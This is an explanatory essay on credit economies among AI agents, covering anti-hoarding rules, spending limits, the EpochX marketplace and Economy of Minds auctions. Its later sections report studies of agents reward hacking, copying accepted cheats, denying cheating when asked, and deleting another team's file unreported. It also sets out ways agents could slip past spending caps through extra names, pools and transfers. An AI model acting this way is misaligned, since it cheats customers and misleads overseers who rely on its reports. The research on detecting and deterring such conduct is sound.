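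The cap also encourages waste. Before the sweep, builder could spend its 2,561 surplus credits on 170,000 fragments of Opus, since it would lose the credits anyway. The operator would have to pay for that model time, but would pay nothing if the credits were deleted. The spending limits help because builder would need at least six purchases spread over three clock hours to use up the surplus.

A cap would preserve more of the incentive to earn credits if the exchange bought the excess. *When do token systems stabilize?* (Sentenac, Yang and Yu, 2026) describes another recent design for trading favours, which bounds token holdings and uses money payments when a participant reaches the bound or leaves. In an agent exchange, this would make credits convertible into money, which would bring problems of fraud.

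Expiry takes credits from every agent that earns more than it spends, however small its balance. The frugal agent zero loses 95 per cent of its wages even though its balance is below average. If credits lasted longer, expiry would act as a cap proportional to income. With a 30-day life and the oldest credits spent first, builder could accumulate about 160,000 credits before its daily losses matched its daily surplus. Until then, it would have some reason to keep working.

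Expiry dates put agents under strong pressure to spend credits wastefully before they lapse. They also complicate the accounts. *Digital Currency and Economic Crises* (2020), a proposal for state-backed digital money, would mark tokens by "vintage", or time of issue, and concedes that tokens of different vintages are not perfect substitutes. An agent joining a shared pool would naturally contribute its oldest credits. Some commercial products already use a softer form of expiry, in which credits included in a monthly plan lapse but credits bought separately carry over.

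**Demurrage** takes the least here, but it takes something from everyone, including claude, which is already running down its savings. Work still pays, since an agent keeps 99 per cent of each new credit for the first month. A balance stops growing when the charge equals the surplus, so it levels off at

$$B^{*}=\frac{s}{r}$$

where $s$ is the daily surplus and $r$ the daily rate. For builder, with a surplus of 4,561 a day, the Wära's rate gives a level of about 13.7 million credits. A rate of 10 per cent a day would bring it down to 45,610.

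Demurrage rates designed for people's money are far too low for this purpose. *Economic Principles of PoPCoin, a Democratic Time-based Cryptocurrency* (2020) treats the reciprocal of a demurrage rate as the money's effective lifetime, and finds 2 to 5 per cent a year reasonable. By that measure, the Wära's rate of 1 per cent a month gives a lifetime of more than eight years. Opus fell to a third of its old price in a single release. If the exchange had passed that cut on, saved credits would have bought three times as much Opus, and a charge of 1 per cent a month would barely have reduced the reward for waiting.

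The Wära's history gives only limited support for demurrage. Holders had to buy a stamp each month to keep a note at face value, which gave them a reason to spend it before the next charge. In 1931 a bankrupt coal mine at Schwanenkirchen reopened with a loan made mostly in Wära and paid its workers two-thirds of their wages in it. Local trade improved until the finance ministry banned the experiment that October. But because the loan had reopened the mine, it's hard to tell how much the monthly charge contributed to the improvement.

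The mechanism also depended on one person's spending becoming another's income, which doesn't happen on the exchange. A rule that speeds up spending there mainly increases model use, whether or not the work needs it.

The levy moves credits from the three richest agents to the other three and leaves the total unchanged. It returns 279 credits to claude, about 40 per cent of what that agent lost that day. At builder's balance, each extra credit raises the agent's next levy by about 0.12 credits, so builder still has a reason to work and only a weak reason to spend early.

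In simulations by Elokda and colleagues, half the agents cared much more about the future than the rest. This patient half accumulated far more karma and won the resource more often. The tax reduced the gap, which was already fairly small. The agents earned karma by giving way rather than by working, so the result doesn't show whether a tax would make agents work less.

For the exchange, the levy looks like the best of the four rules because it helps the agent that is running out of credits and does little damage to incentives. It does not slow the growth in total credits, which occurs because the exchange pays out three times as many credits as it takes in.

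*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes an economy that avoids that growth by returning all payments to users after each round, which keeps the average balance constant. If the exchange likewise paid wages only from the 6,795 credits it collected, every wage would shrink to a third and the bug fix would pay 148. The total supply of credits would then hold steady, but claude would lose 2,865 credits a day and reach its reserve on the fourth day.

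### Labour vouchers and the choice of worker

Two other approaches take no credits away. The first stops credits from circulating. Josiah Warren and Robert Owen proposed labour vouchers in the 1820s. In the later version that Marx described, a worker receives a certificate for hours worked and exchanges it for consumer goods. The worker cannot transfer the certificate to anyone else, and it is cancelled at the first purchase.

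The exchange's credits are close to this. They preserve the incentive to work and create no deadline for spending. They also restrict what a rich agent can do, since builder cannot use its 14,561 credits to hire, lend to or bribe another agent. A ban on transfers limits an agent's power over others more directly than a cap does, but it also prevents agents from paying specialists for help.

The other approach is to direct new work to agents with low balances. In the model of Sentenac and colleagues, each request goes to a few randomly chosen candidates, and the one with the fewest tokens does the job. They cite a result that when every agent is equally likely to make requests and to be available, two candidates per request are enough to keep balances from drifting apart without limit, while one is not. They then prove that choosing the candidate with the fewest tokens keeps balances stable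 whenever any rule of this kind can.

Even the best rule can fail when agents are specialised. In one of their examples, a central agent can trade with four outer agents, each of which can serve only the central agent and itself. The four make 80 per cent of the requests, but at least one of them is available to do a job only 79.2 per cent of the time, so their combined debt grows steadily. With three outer agents instead of four, the system is stable.

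On the exchange, the rule would offer the next bug to claude before builder, provided claude could fix it. Because the exchange pays wages in newly minted tokens, this would narrow the gaps between agents' balances without slowing the growth of the total supply.

### Holding caps in use

Capping token balances requires someone who can see them. Xu, van der Schaar and Zame (2011) rule out caps in *Designing Practicable Distributed Exchange for Online Communities* because their designer cannot see who holds tokens after issuing them. Most agent systems keep a ledger, so an operator could impose a cap, but products for agents usually limit spending instead.

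The nearest deployed rule is Auto-Collect, an optional setting in Ampersend, Edge & Node's wallet service for agents. Ampersend's *Configuration* page explains that the owner chooses a trigger balance and a reserve. When the agent's wallet reaches the trigger balance, the service moves everything above the reserve to the owner's account. Ampersend gives no default for either amount.

Unlike the cap in the table, this rule gives the surplus to the owner, who runs the agent and so still benefits from its earnings. The owner also sets the rule, which applies to real funds, whereas an operator would set a cap for everyone in a credit economy.

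Human payment accounts have stricter balance caps. Wise, a money-transfer company, tells businesses that build on its service that some countries limit how much a customer may hold. These businesses can check how much more a customer may hold before making a deposit, and name another account to receive any excess at the end of the day. This is the same end-of-day sweep as in the 12,000-credit example, except that the customer keeps the money.

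No published results show how agents behave under Auto-Collect or a fixed holding cap, so the evidence on caps comes from theory and human currencies.

### The most an agent can spend

Spending limits have a clearer safety value, and it is easy to derive. An agent with a daily limit of $D$ can spend at most $TD$ over $T$ days. It also can't spend credits it never had, so its spending cannot exceed its opening balance $B$ plus its income $Y$ over the period. Its total spending $S$ therefore satisfies

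$$S\le \min(TD,\;B+Y)$$

On the exchange, the 500-credit reserve is subtracted from the second term. If claude starts with 10,000 credits and earns 3,255 a day, the daily limit caps its first-day spending at 10,000. Over three days the limit would allow 30,000, but claude would have only 19,265 available. From the second day on, its balance protects the operator more than the daily limit does.

A holding cap can be useful even where hoarding harms no one, because it limits how much a faulty agent can waste. After 30 repetitions of the simulated day, builder would have 146,830 credits. Suppose a fault then makes it stop earning and buy useless model time for a week before anyone notices. The daily limit would let it waste 70,000 credits. With a cap of 12,000 and the same reserve, it could waste only 11,500.

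The balance in a real wallet also limits how much an agent can lose. *Agentic wallet contracts*, documentation for wallets on the TON blockchain, advises owners to deposit only what they can accept losing, since an agent could spend its whole balance before the owner reacts. Automatic refills remove this protection. Ampersend, for example, can top an agent's wallet back up to its daily limit from the owner's main account, so the owner has to rely on the daily and monthly limits to cap losses.

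If the exchange's daily limit resets at midnight, an agent could spend 10,000 credits in the ten hours before midnight and 10,000 more in the ten hours after. Cobo, another wallet provider, avoids this with a rolling window, which adds up spending over the previous 24 hours at each payment.

### Several names, pools and transfers

The bound applies to one wallet, and the exchange looks up limits by the agent's name. An owner with $n$ agents can spend up to $nTD$, so one person running all six agents could spend 60,000 credits a day. If a new name also came with the 10,000 credits that each original agent received, that name would raise both terms of the bound.

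An agent can use extra names to get around two of the four anti-hoarding rules, the cap and the levy. Under a cap of 12,000 credits, two names can hold 24,000. The levy is even easier to exploit. If builder divided its balance equally between two names, it would pay half as much and collect two equal shares, turning a loss of 229 credits into a gain of about 529. Demurrage takes 1 per cent however an agent divides its credits. Splitting doesn't avoid expiry either, as long as credits keep their original date when they move. If a transfer renewed the date, two agents could stop their savings from expiring by swapping them.

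The exchange's pools offer another way around the limits. The published check needs an agent's name and wallet balance, and a pool's record has no field for a limit. Two agents could apparently put in 330 credits each for the 660-credit purchase that the software refused to let claude make.

A pool avoids the limit on a single transaction, and it also avoids the hourly and daily limits if contributions don't count as spending. It could also hide savings from a balance cap, since builder could move its surplus there before the end-of-day sweep and use it later.

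Transfers would make evasion even easier. An agent near its cap could pay a partner for a trivial job, then get the credits back later when the partner hires it. An agent that had reached its spending limit could send credits to one that hadn't.

The obvious remedy is to count all of an owner's wallets and pools together, which requires knowing who owns them. Circle, the company behind the dollar-backed currency USDC, partly does this by offering a global limit for one wallet across all the blockchains it supports. Without a global limit, each chain with no limit of its own gets a default of 100 USDC a month, so a wallet on five such chains could apparently move 500 USDC a month. Even with a global limit, if an agent has already approved another party to draw on its funds, that party can do so outside Circle's checks.

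The agent must also be unable to alter or bypass the check. Fireblocks, which provides custody for digital assets, keeps spending limits outside its payment agent's code. The agent has to ask Fireblocks to sign each payment, and Fireblocks applies the limits at that point.

### Limits checked too late

A spending limit works only if the system applies it before the money is spent. Microsoft describes this problem with monthly budgets in an account of TokenOps, its system for controlling what agents spend on model use. A monthly budget relies on a total that is known only after the calls are made, and a single task may involve hundreds of calls, so the task that overspent may already have finished when the limit takes effect.

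Microsoft's own test system had a related bug. A research agent and a summarising agent shared a $2 budget for one task, but each ran as a separate process that counted only its own spending, so together they could spend $4 while passing every check. The developers moved the count to one shared ledger. They also made the system refuse any call whose highest possible cost exceeded the remaining budget.

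The same thing could happen with one agent that sends requests in parallel. Suppose an agent on the exchange has used 810 of its 1,000 credits for the hour and sends two requests for 150 each. Either alone would bring the total to 960. If the software checks both before recording either, it approves both and the total reaches 1,110. In general, if $m$ requests can pass the check before the ledger catches up, and each costs at most $c$, the daily limit becomes

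$$S_{\text{day}}\le D+mc$$

An agent that starts many helpers at once makes $m$ large. To restore the original limit, the system has to reserve the maximum cost of each request before sending it and return the unused part afterwards. Reserving the maximum matters even for a single request, because nobody knows in advance exactly how long a language model's answer will be. The exchange's code avoids this problem by taking the number of fragments as given.

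Strict checking slows the work a little because, when agents run in separate processes, TokenOps must query the shared ledger over the network before each call. By default, it reads a local copy and corrects the total just after the call, which is faster but allows some overspending. An operator can reasonably accept that for cheap calls, where $mc$ is small, and require the strict check for expensive ones.

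In 27 scored trials, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 and raised the number of runs that succeeded within the budget from 18 to 26. Part of the saving came from switching the agent to a cheaper model at about 80 per cent of the budget and instructing it to answer from what it already had. The trials compared TokenOps with having no cost control, so they don't show how much the shared ledger or the advance check contributed. Microsoft also acknowledges that a cost limit cannot be used to determine whether the money bought a correct answer.

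## Paying only for accepted work: the EpochX marketplace

Spending limits don't ensure that the money buys good work. In EpochX, a marketplace that Wang and colleagues presented in March 2026, payment depends on the customer accepting the result.

### One task from bounty to payment

Suppose a small company posts a task for a market report with a bounty of 100 credits. (The amounts in this example are invented.) EpochX locks the credits in escrow, so the company can't spend them on anything else while the task is open. An agent claims the task. A person could have claimed it too, because people and agents have the same rights on the platform.

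The agent looks through a shared library of skills, which are reusable programs and procedures from earlier tasks. If several skills do the same thing, it can compare their speed, cost and record of success. It decides to write the report itself and delegate the rest. It offers 30 credits for collecting sales figures and 25 for drawing charts. A person takes the first job and another agent takes the second.

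These offers have to satisfy the budget rule

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_{t_i}\le b_t$$

where $b_t$ is the bounty on the whole task and $b_{t_i}$ is the bounty on its $i$-th part. Here the parts add up to 55, well under 100. The chart agent may divide its 25 credits among further helpers under the same rule.

When the report is finished, the company accepts or rejects it, and the settlement rule is all or nothing:

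$$\text{settle}(t)=\begin{cases} b_t & \text{if the company accepts}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the company accepts, the person gets 30 credits, the chart agent 25 and the lead agent the remaining 45. If the lead agent used 20 credits' worth of model time, it makes a profit of 25.

Workers can revise and resubmit rejected work. In one EpochX task, a customer asked for an academic paper on Japan's trade union federation and rejected the first draft because the research was thin, the charts were weak and the discussion was incomplete. The worker used additional research and charting skills from the library and submitted a version of about 12,000 words, which the customer accepted.

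The formulas don't specify who bears the loss if both helpers do their parts well but the company permanently rejects the market report. Wang and colleagues write that subtasks have economic meaning "only when they contribute to accepted work", which suggests that the helpers also go unpaid. If the lead agent must pay them regardless, it loses 75 credits on a rejected report and needs at least a 75 per cent chance of acceptance to break even. If the helpers share the risk, the lead agent stakes only its own 20 credits to earn 45, and a 44 per cent chance is enough. But the helper who collected the figures can then lose 30 credits because of a badly written conclusion.

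Workers can also earn from a skill after the task is over. If a worker creates a skill $s$ and others use it $u_s$ times, its total reward is

$$R_s=\sum_{j=1}^{u_s}\alpha_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the payment for the $j$-th use. Suppose the lead agent turns its method into a skill that earns 2 credits for each of the first ten uses and 1 credit for each of the next twenty. After thirty uses it has earned 40 credits, nearly as much as its share of the original bounty.

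Wang and colleagues don't give values for $\alpha_j$ or say who pays the reward. If the later user pays, the reward only transfers existing credits. If the platform mints it, two cooperating agents could create credits by repeatedly using each other's skills. The formula counts only "validated" uses, but the paper doesn't explain how to tell a real use from a staged one.

### What the paper establishes

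Wang and colleagues show that the process can run from posting to payment. In their best-documented case, a worker made two promotional videos for EpochX itself, 58 and 30 seconds long. The worker adapted an existing video skill, delivered the source code with the videos, and received a bounty of 50 credits. The adapted version became a new skill in the library.

That is the only case with a stated price. The paper on Japanese unions was rejected, revised and then paid for, but its bounty isn't given. In the remaining case, agents plan a household move and people carry it out. This reads like a scenario, with no record of a bounty or an acceptance.

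The paper reports no completion rates, user numbers, typical prices or disputes, and it doesn't compare EpochX with another way of organising the same work. Wang and colleagues call their evidence "case-based" and leave large-scale evaluation and stronger automatic verification to future work. Their central claim, that rewards lead to more skills and more skills attract more work, is therefore still a proposal.

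The paper also gives no rule for how credits first enter the system. Posting a bounty takes credits, and participants get credits from bounties and reuse, so someone must start with some. The instructions for the platform's command-line program, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *EpochX CLI*, say that agents earn credits "through contributions" but don't explain where the first customer's credits came from. A starting grant for every newcomer would solve this problem but would encourage participants to create fake accounts (sybils) to collect more grants.

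The paper also sets no maximum balance. Credits on EpochX circulate among participants, so hoarding can do the harm that the scrip model predicts. Reuse rewards could make hoarding worse, because the creator of a popular skill keeps earning without doing more work, whereas an ordinary agent in that model stops earning at its threshold. Wang and colleagues also plan to explore links to stablecoins, digital currencies tied to ordinary money. Such a link would make the credits convertible.

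### Limiting what the work itself consumes

The budget rule limits what participants promise to pay one another, but not how much model time each uses trying to earn the bounty.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a four-agent research system that an engineering team was running in late 2025. Two of the agents fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification, and nobody noticed for eleven days. The bill came to $47,000. The system had no stopping condition, budget or live cost monitoring. On EpochX, escrow would have protected a customer from this bill, but the agents' owner would still have had to pay all of it.

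Ye and Tan propose attaching limits to every task, covering model use, calls to outside services, web searches, time and money. An agent can delegate part of its task with part of its budget, subject to a conservation rule:

$$\sum_{j} c_j^{(r)}\le B^{(r)}\quad\text{for every resource } r$$

Here $c_j^{(r)}$ is the amount of resource $r$ that agent $j$ consumes, and $B^{(r)}$ is the total available.

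Suppose three agents share a budget of 100,000 tokens (word fragments). The coordinator gives each agent 30,000 and holds back 10,000, in line with Ye and Tan's advice to reserve 10 to 15 per cent. The first agent finishes after using 18,000. Its unused 12,000 go back to the reserve, which now has 22,000 for an agent that runs short. On EpochX, a worker that used fewer tokens would keep the saving as profit, which encourages it to economise but also to skimp on the work.

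Ye and Tan ran four experiments. In the largest, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. With a contract, the pair could use up to 50,000 fragments and three rounds of revision. Without one, they had up to six rounds and no limit on fragments. The contract cut average use by 90 per cent, from 34,606 fragments to 3,461. The pair solved 37 problems with the contract and 42 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

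This saving probably came from the lower limit on rounds and from messages reminding the agents how much budget they had left. The 50,000-fragment limit cannot have produced it, because the variance Ye and Tan report for the contracted runs is too small for any run to have used even 30,000 fragments.

The next experiment tested the conservation rule on 50 research topics, with three agents working in sequence. The coordinator never allocated more than the total, but one agent used 56,000 fragments against an allowance of 40,000 before the system stopped it. This happened because the system can measure a model call's usage only after the call ends. The contracts can therefore stop a loop of many calls, but they can't prevent a single call from exceeding the allowance. Quality scores varied much less with contracts, with a standard deviation of 1.75 against 9.07. Most of that gap came from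 one disastrous run without a contract, and excluding it reduces the variance ratio from 26.7 to 1.4.

In 24 exercises where agents wrote urgent crisis messages, those with contracts used 23 per cent fewer fragments with no measurable loss of quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it.

The last experiment compared three kinds of contract on 50 logic puzzles. Agents solved 70 per cent with eight seconds and no extended reasoning, 76 per cent with ten seconds and a little reasoning, and 86 per cent with thirty seconds and more reasoning. When workers earn only from accepted work, a tight reasoning budget will therefore lose them some payments, because more of their work will be rejected.

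### Why a fair bounty is hard to set

To set a bounty, a customer needs some idea of what the work will cost. Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, describes a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Sandy Pentland, Jiaxin Pei and others of agents doing coding tasks. When the same agent repeated a task, the cost varied by up to 30 times. An agent rereads everything it has done before each step, so an early detour makes all the later steps more expensive. The models consistently underestimated their own token use, and a task's difficulty for people didn't reliably predict its cost. Pei calls this the fundamental bottleneck for pricing agents by results.

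Suppose nine runs in ten cost 10 credits and the tenth costs 300, a 30-fold range. The average is 39 credits, so a worker needs a bounty of at least 39 to break even on average, although the task usually costs 10. A worker with a balance of 100 can't finish the expensive run.

A budget for each attempt helps here. If the worker abandons any run that reaches 50 credits, nine out of ten attempts succeed at a total cost of 140 credits, so a bounty of 16 credits covers the costs. The customer has to repost one task in ten. This works because the cost varies between attempts at the same task, so an abandoned task may well be cheap on the next attempt. It wouldn't help with a task that is expensive every time.

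Bidding, as on Diagon, is another way to find a price, but when bidders misjudge their costs, the lowest bid will often come from the agent that underestimated them the most. If that agent wins the task, it must either lose money or find a cheaper way to get its work accepted.

### When the verifier accepts faked work

EpochX pays for work that the customer accepts, so bad work can earn credits if the customer can't tell it from good work. Some SETI@home volunteers returned fake results just to climb a ranking. Credits that buy computing time add a material reason to cheat.

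In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 AI models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited 1,518 attempts to see how often they passed without doing the task. On average the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time, but 37.1 per cent of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions, so the models solved only 26.1 per cent of the tasks legitimately. A customer who offered 100 credits for each pass would have paid about 159 for each legitimate solution. Strict instructions against cheating, with a warning that it meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more.

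Work needs to be checked because asking the worker about it afterwards is unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

In a marketplace, one agent's accepted work can also influence the next agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

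Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone, but in teams 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any work by teammates. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the tests the agents could see. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. They did so even though they weren't earning credits, and workers in a marketplace all get a similar instruction about how to get paid.

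Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the shared record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70 per cent versus 32 per cent). This difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

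Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But on a second problem in the same networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so a cheat that spreads on one task may not spread on another.

The results also depend on the model. Most of the experiments used one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. If the same faulty test had decided acceptance under EpochX's settlement rule, those 84 honest agents would have earned nothing and the cheats would have earned the full bounty, so honest agents would run out of credits first.

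Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, tried something similar in a real code project. He planted an approved test hack and ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 200 times. It never copied or removed the hack. The lack of copying may reflect the model more than the setting, since the Claude model in Vaid's study didn't copy cheats either.

Shared libraries are an obvious way for agents to copy one another. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One found a way to get false proofs past the automatic checker, and the platform added every accepted proof to a shared library. Other agents searched the library for good techniques and found the false proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 of its remaining problems.

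EpochX has a similar library and checks new skills before admitting them, for example by running them in isolation and testing them. If those checks miss a fault that the customer also missed, a faked method becomes a skill, and its creator earns a reward each time another agent uses it.

### Differences between models

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It includes cheating rates for 20 models. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The table also includes rates for four models, taken from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

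| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan also counts cases that don't involve tampering with a score. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. A customer who checked only the free space would have paid for this work, even though it harmed a team that had no part in the transaction.

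These rates are averages over Gray Swan's own scenarios, so they don't predict how often a model would cheat on an ordinary bounty. Models can also rank differently on different tests. Claude Opus 5.5 has a higher rate here than the two OpenAI models, but it never cheated in Vaid's experiments, where every OpenAI model he tested became more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat. A marketplace that admitted models based on one ranking could easily choose the wrong ones.

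### Automatic tests

Tests take few resources to run and treat every worker alike, but workers can try to pass the test without doing the task. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which workers can't tailor their answers to. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that hidden tests did little to improve detection of cheating on their programming problems, while an AI judge that read the code caught clear cases very well.

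Making the test environment harder to tamper with seems more effective. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple protections cut the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative fall of 87.7 per cent, and agents completed as many tasks as before. But models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. In a marketplace, hard tasks are likely to carry the largest bounties, so cheating may be most likely where the most credits are at stake. For much of the work on EpochX, including the paper on Japanese unions, nobody could write a complete test.

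### Independent reviewers

On EpochX, the customer who posts a task also reviews the work. Customers have a reason to look for faults, but they also have a reason to reject good work, because they don't pay for rejected work and have already seen the result. The paper describes no appeal process. Customers could also accept bad work deliberately. Someone with two accounts could post a task from one, complete it badly from the other and accept the result. The bounty would stay with the same owner, and the skills used would gain a record of success that attracts other users.

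A third party avoids some of these conflicts, and an AI reviewer can do the job well. In one of Vaid's experiments, a reviewer running on the same model as the workers approved only 1 of 172 cheats. That would have stopped nearly all the payments for cheating, but 59 of the 172 workers still copied the cheat after seeing it in the shared record, where it was nearly always marked as rejected. Removing rejected work from the record might help, though Vaid has not tested this.

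Reviews also cost credits. If a review costs 5 credits and the bounty is 100, the customer gains from the review only if more than 5 per cent of submissions are fakes that would otherwise be accepted. Somebody has to check the reviewers too, because a reviewer paid a fixed fee per verdict earns just as much by skimming.

### Deposits

Under EpochX's settlement rule, a worker caught faking work only misses out on the bounty. If faking takes almost no effort and the verifier catches it with probability $q$, the expected gain on a bounty $b$ is $(1-q)b$. This is never negative, so the worker has no financial reason not to try.

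A deposit $d$ that the worker forfeits when caught changes the sum. Faking then loses money on average if

$$d>\frac{1-q}{q}\,b$$

For a bounty of 100 credits, the deposit needed to deter fake work is just over 11 credits if the verifier catches nine fakes in ten, more than 100 if it catches half, and more than 900 if it catches one in ten. Deposits therefore work best when the verifier already catches most fakes.

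Large deposits also exclude newcomers, who have no credits to put down, and take credits out of circulation while the work lasts. They hurt honest workers too when the verifier makes mistakes. If an honest worker wrongly forfeits a 900-credit deposit on one task in twenty, the average loss is 45 credits per task, almost half the bounty.

A deposit deters an agent only if the agent tries to avoid losing credits. Vaid's closest test of this added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author. Copying fell from 96 per cent to 68 per cent, so most agents still copied a cheat after reading that its author had been penalised.

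### Delayed payment

A marketplace can hold the bounty for a few weeks after delivery so that hidden faults have time to appear. This works well for software, which often fails only when people use it, but it helps less with a market report if nobody discovers the errors.

If the marketplace delays acceptance as well as payment, other agents also have time to warn about cheating. In Vaid's experiments, an honest agent's warning worked much better before acceptance. After reading the warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record didn't mark the cheat as accepted, compared with 82 per cent when it did.

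The worker, however, must pay for its model time immediately. An agent that completes ten tasks a day at a cost of 20 credits each needs 6,000 credits to cover a 30-day wait for its first payment. If its costs vary as widely as in the Stanford study, it needs a good deal more. Long delays therefore favour agents that are already rich, or whose owners are, and give every worker a sound reason to build up a large balance.

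## Wealth, rent and bankruptcy among agents: Economy of Minds

An agent that runs out of credits on EpochX can no longer hire anyone. In *Economy of Minds*, a system that researchers at Harvard and MIT published in June 2026, the software deletes such an agent and may write a replacement. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) use credits, which they call wealth, to improve a group of agents during training. Agents compete in auctions for the right to take the next step of a task, and they pay a regular rent. The software uses the richest agents as patterns for new ones.

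### The bucket brigade and the Hayek machine

The payment rule dates from the 1980s. When a task takes many steps and only the last one brings a reward, it is hard to tell how much the earlier steps contributed. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) dealt with this by treating each step as a purchase. Its programs consisted of simple rules, each with a number called its strength. Rules that fitted the situation bid a fraction of their strength, the highest bidders acted, and each paid its bid to the rules that had set up the situation. A rule therefore lasted only if later rules paid it at least as much as it paid out.

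The method needs no record of who did what, but it is slow. Credit moves back one step each time a successful sequence repeats, so it takes about ten repetitions to reach a rule ten steps before the reward. Holland suggested that rules that stay active throughout a plan could speed this up.

*Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) built on this idea with the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) gives the fullest account. The agents in that paper were short programs that bid for control of the whole task. Each winner paid the previous winner, acted, and then sold control at the next auction.

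Baum and Durdanovic thought Holland's systems had failed on hard problems because every rule active when a reward arrived got a share of it, so a rule could profit just by being active at the right time. In the Hayek machine, only one agent at a time owned the task, and each agent's payments went in full to other agents.

The test was a puzzle that involves copying a stack of coloured blocks. The agents started as random code, with a built-in function that counted correctly placed blocks. In the best run, the agents learned to solve almost 90 per cent of puzzles with 200-block stacks, while other learning methods could solve puzzles with at most eight blocks.

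The machine stopped working when its rules were relaxed. When a lottery weighted by bids replaced the rule that the highest bid wins, the machine never got past six blocks. When new agents received money from outside the system, the population evolved to exploit that money and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. A tax that drained money too fast left a population of essentially random agents.

### One task, solved and failed

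In Economy of Minds, an agent is a language model with its own prompt, a fixed bid and a balance of wealth. All the agents in a run use the same model, so they differ only in these three things.

1. Every agent looks at the work so far and decides whether it has something to contribute.
2. The software picks the highest bidder among the agents that answered yes, at random if there is a tie.
3. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first winner pays the system, which removes those credits.
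4. The winner acts, for example by searching company filings or editing code, and collects any reward that follows.

If agent $a_t$ wins step $t$ with a bid of $b_{a_t}$ and collects a reward of $r_t$, the balances change by

$$W_{a_t}\leftarrow W_{a_t}-b_{a_t}+r_t,\qquad W_{a_{t-1}}\leftarrow W_{a_{t-1}}+b_{a_t}$$

Suppose a search agent bids 2, a reader bids 3 and an answerer bids 4, and they act in that order. The reward is 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

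| Agent | Pays | Receives if solved | Gain | Receives if failed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search agent | 2 | 3 | +1 | 3 | +1 |
| Reader | 3 | 4 | +1 | 4 | +1 |
| Answerer | 4 | 10 | +6 | 0 | −4 |
| All three | | | +8 | | −2 |

The search agent and the reader make the same profit whether the task succeeds or fails, even if the search agent caused the failure by finding the wrong document. The answerer bears the whole loss and breaks even only if the group solves at least 40 per cent of its tasks.

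The earlier agents lose credits for failures only after the answerer is deleted. An answerer that starts with 10 credits falls to −2 after three failures in a row, and the software deletes it. If no other agent then offers to finish the work, the task stops after the reader, which has paid 3 credits and receives nothing. A run of failures can therefore remove agents one after another, starting with the last in the chain.

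Credit for success also moves back to agents that acted earlier, because newcomers outbid existing agents. The software sets an agent's bid the first time the agent is eligible to act, and the bid never changes after that. It sets a newcomer's bid slightly above the highest competing bid, which guarantees that the newcomer wins at least once. Suppose the answerer always succeeds and the software adds altered copies of it with bids of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Once the copy bidding 9 does the job, it gains only 1 per task and the reader gains 6.

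Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid eventually differs from the value of the best agent's action by no more than the newcomer's premium. The proof assumes that the same situation recurs indefinitely, the average payoff stays constant, and good newcomers keep appearing. Their training runs lasted 30 tasks in finance and 100 problems in mathematics, so the theorem describes the long-run trend but doesn't establish how close the bids came in those runs.

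Economy of Minds also tested letting the language models set their own bids, giving all agents the same bid, and making bids proportional to wealth, as Holland did. Frozen bids worked best. This fits Baum's earlier finding, which the paper cites, that adaptive bids can produce speculative bubbles.

### Bankruptcy and replacement

If an agent's balance falls to zero or below during a task, the software deletes the agent, restores the other agents' balances to what they were before the task, and reruns the task. In the example, the search agent and the reader would lose their profit from the failure that bankrupted the answerer but keep their profit from the two earlier failures.

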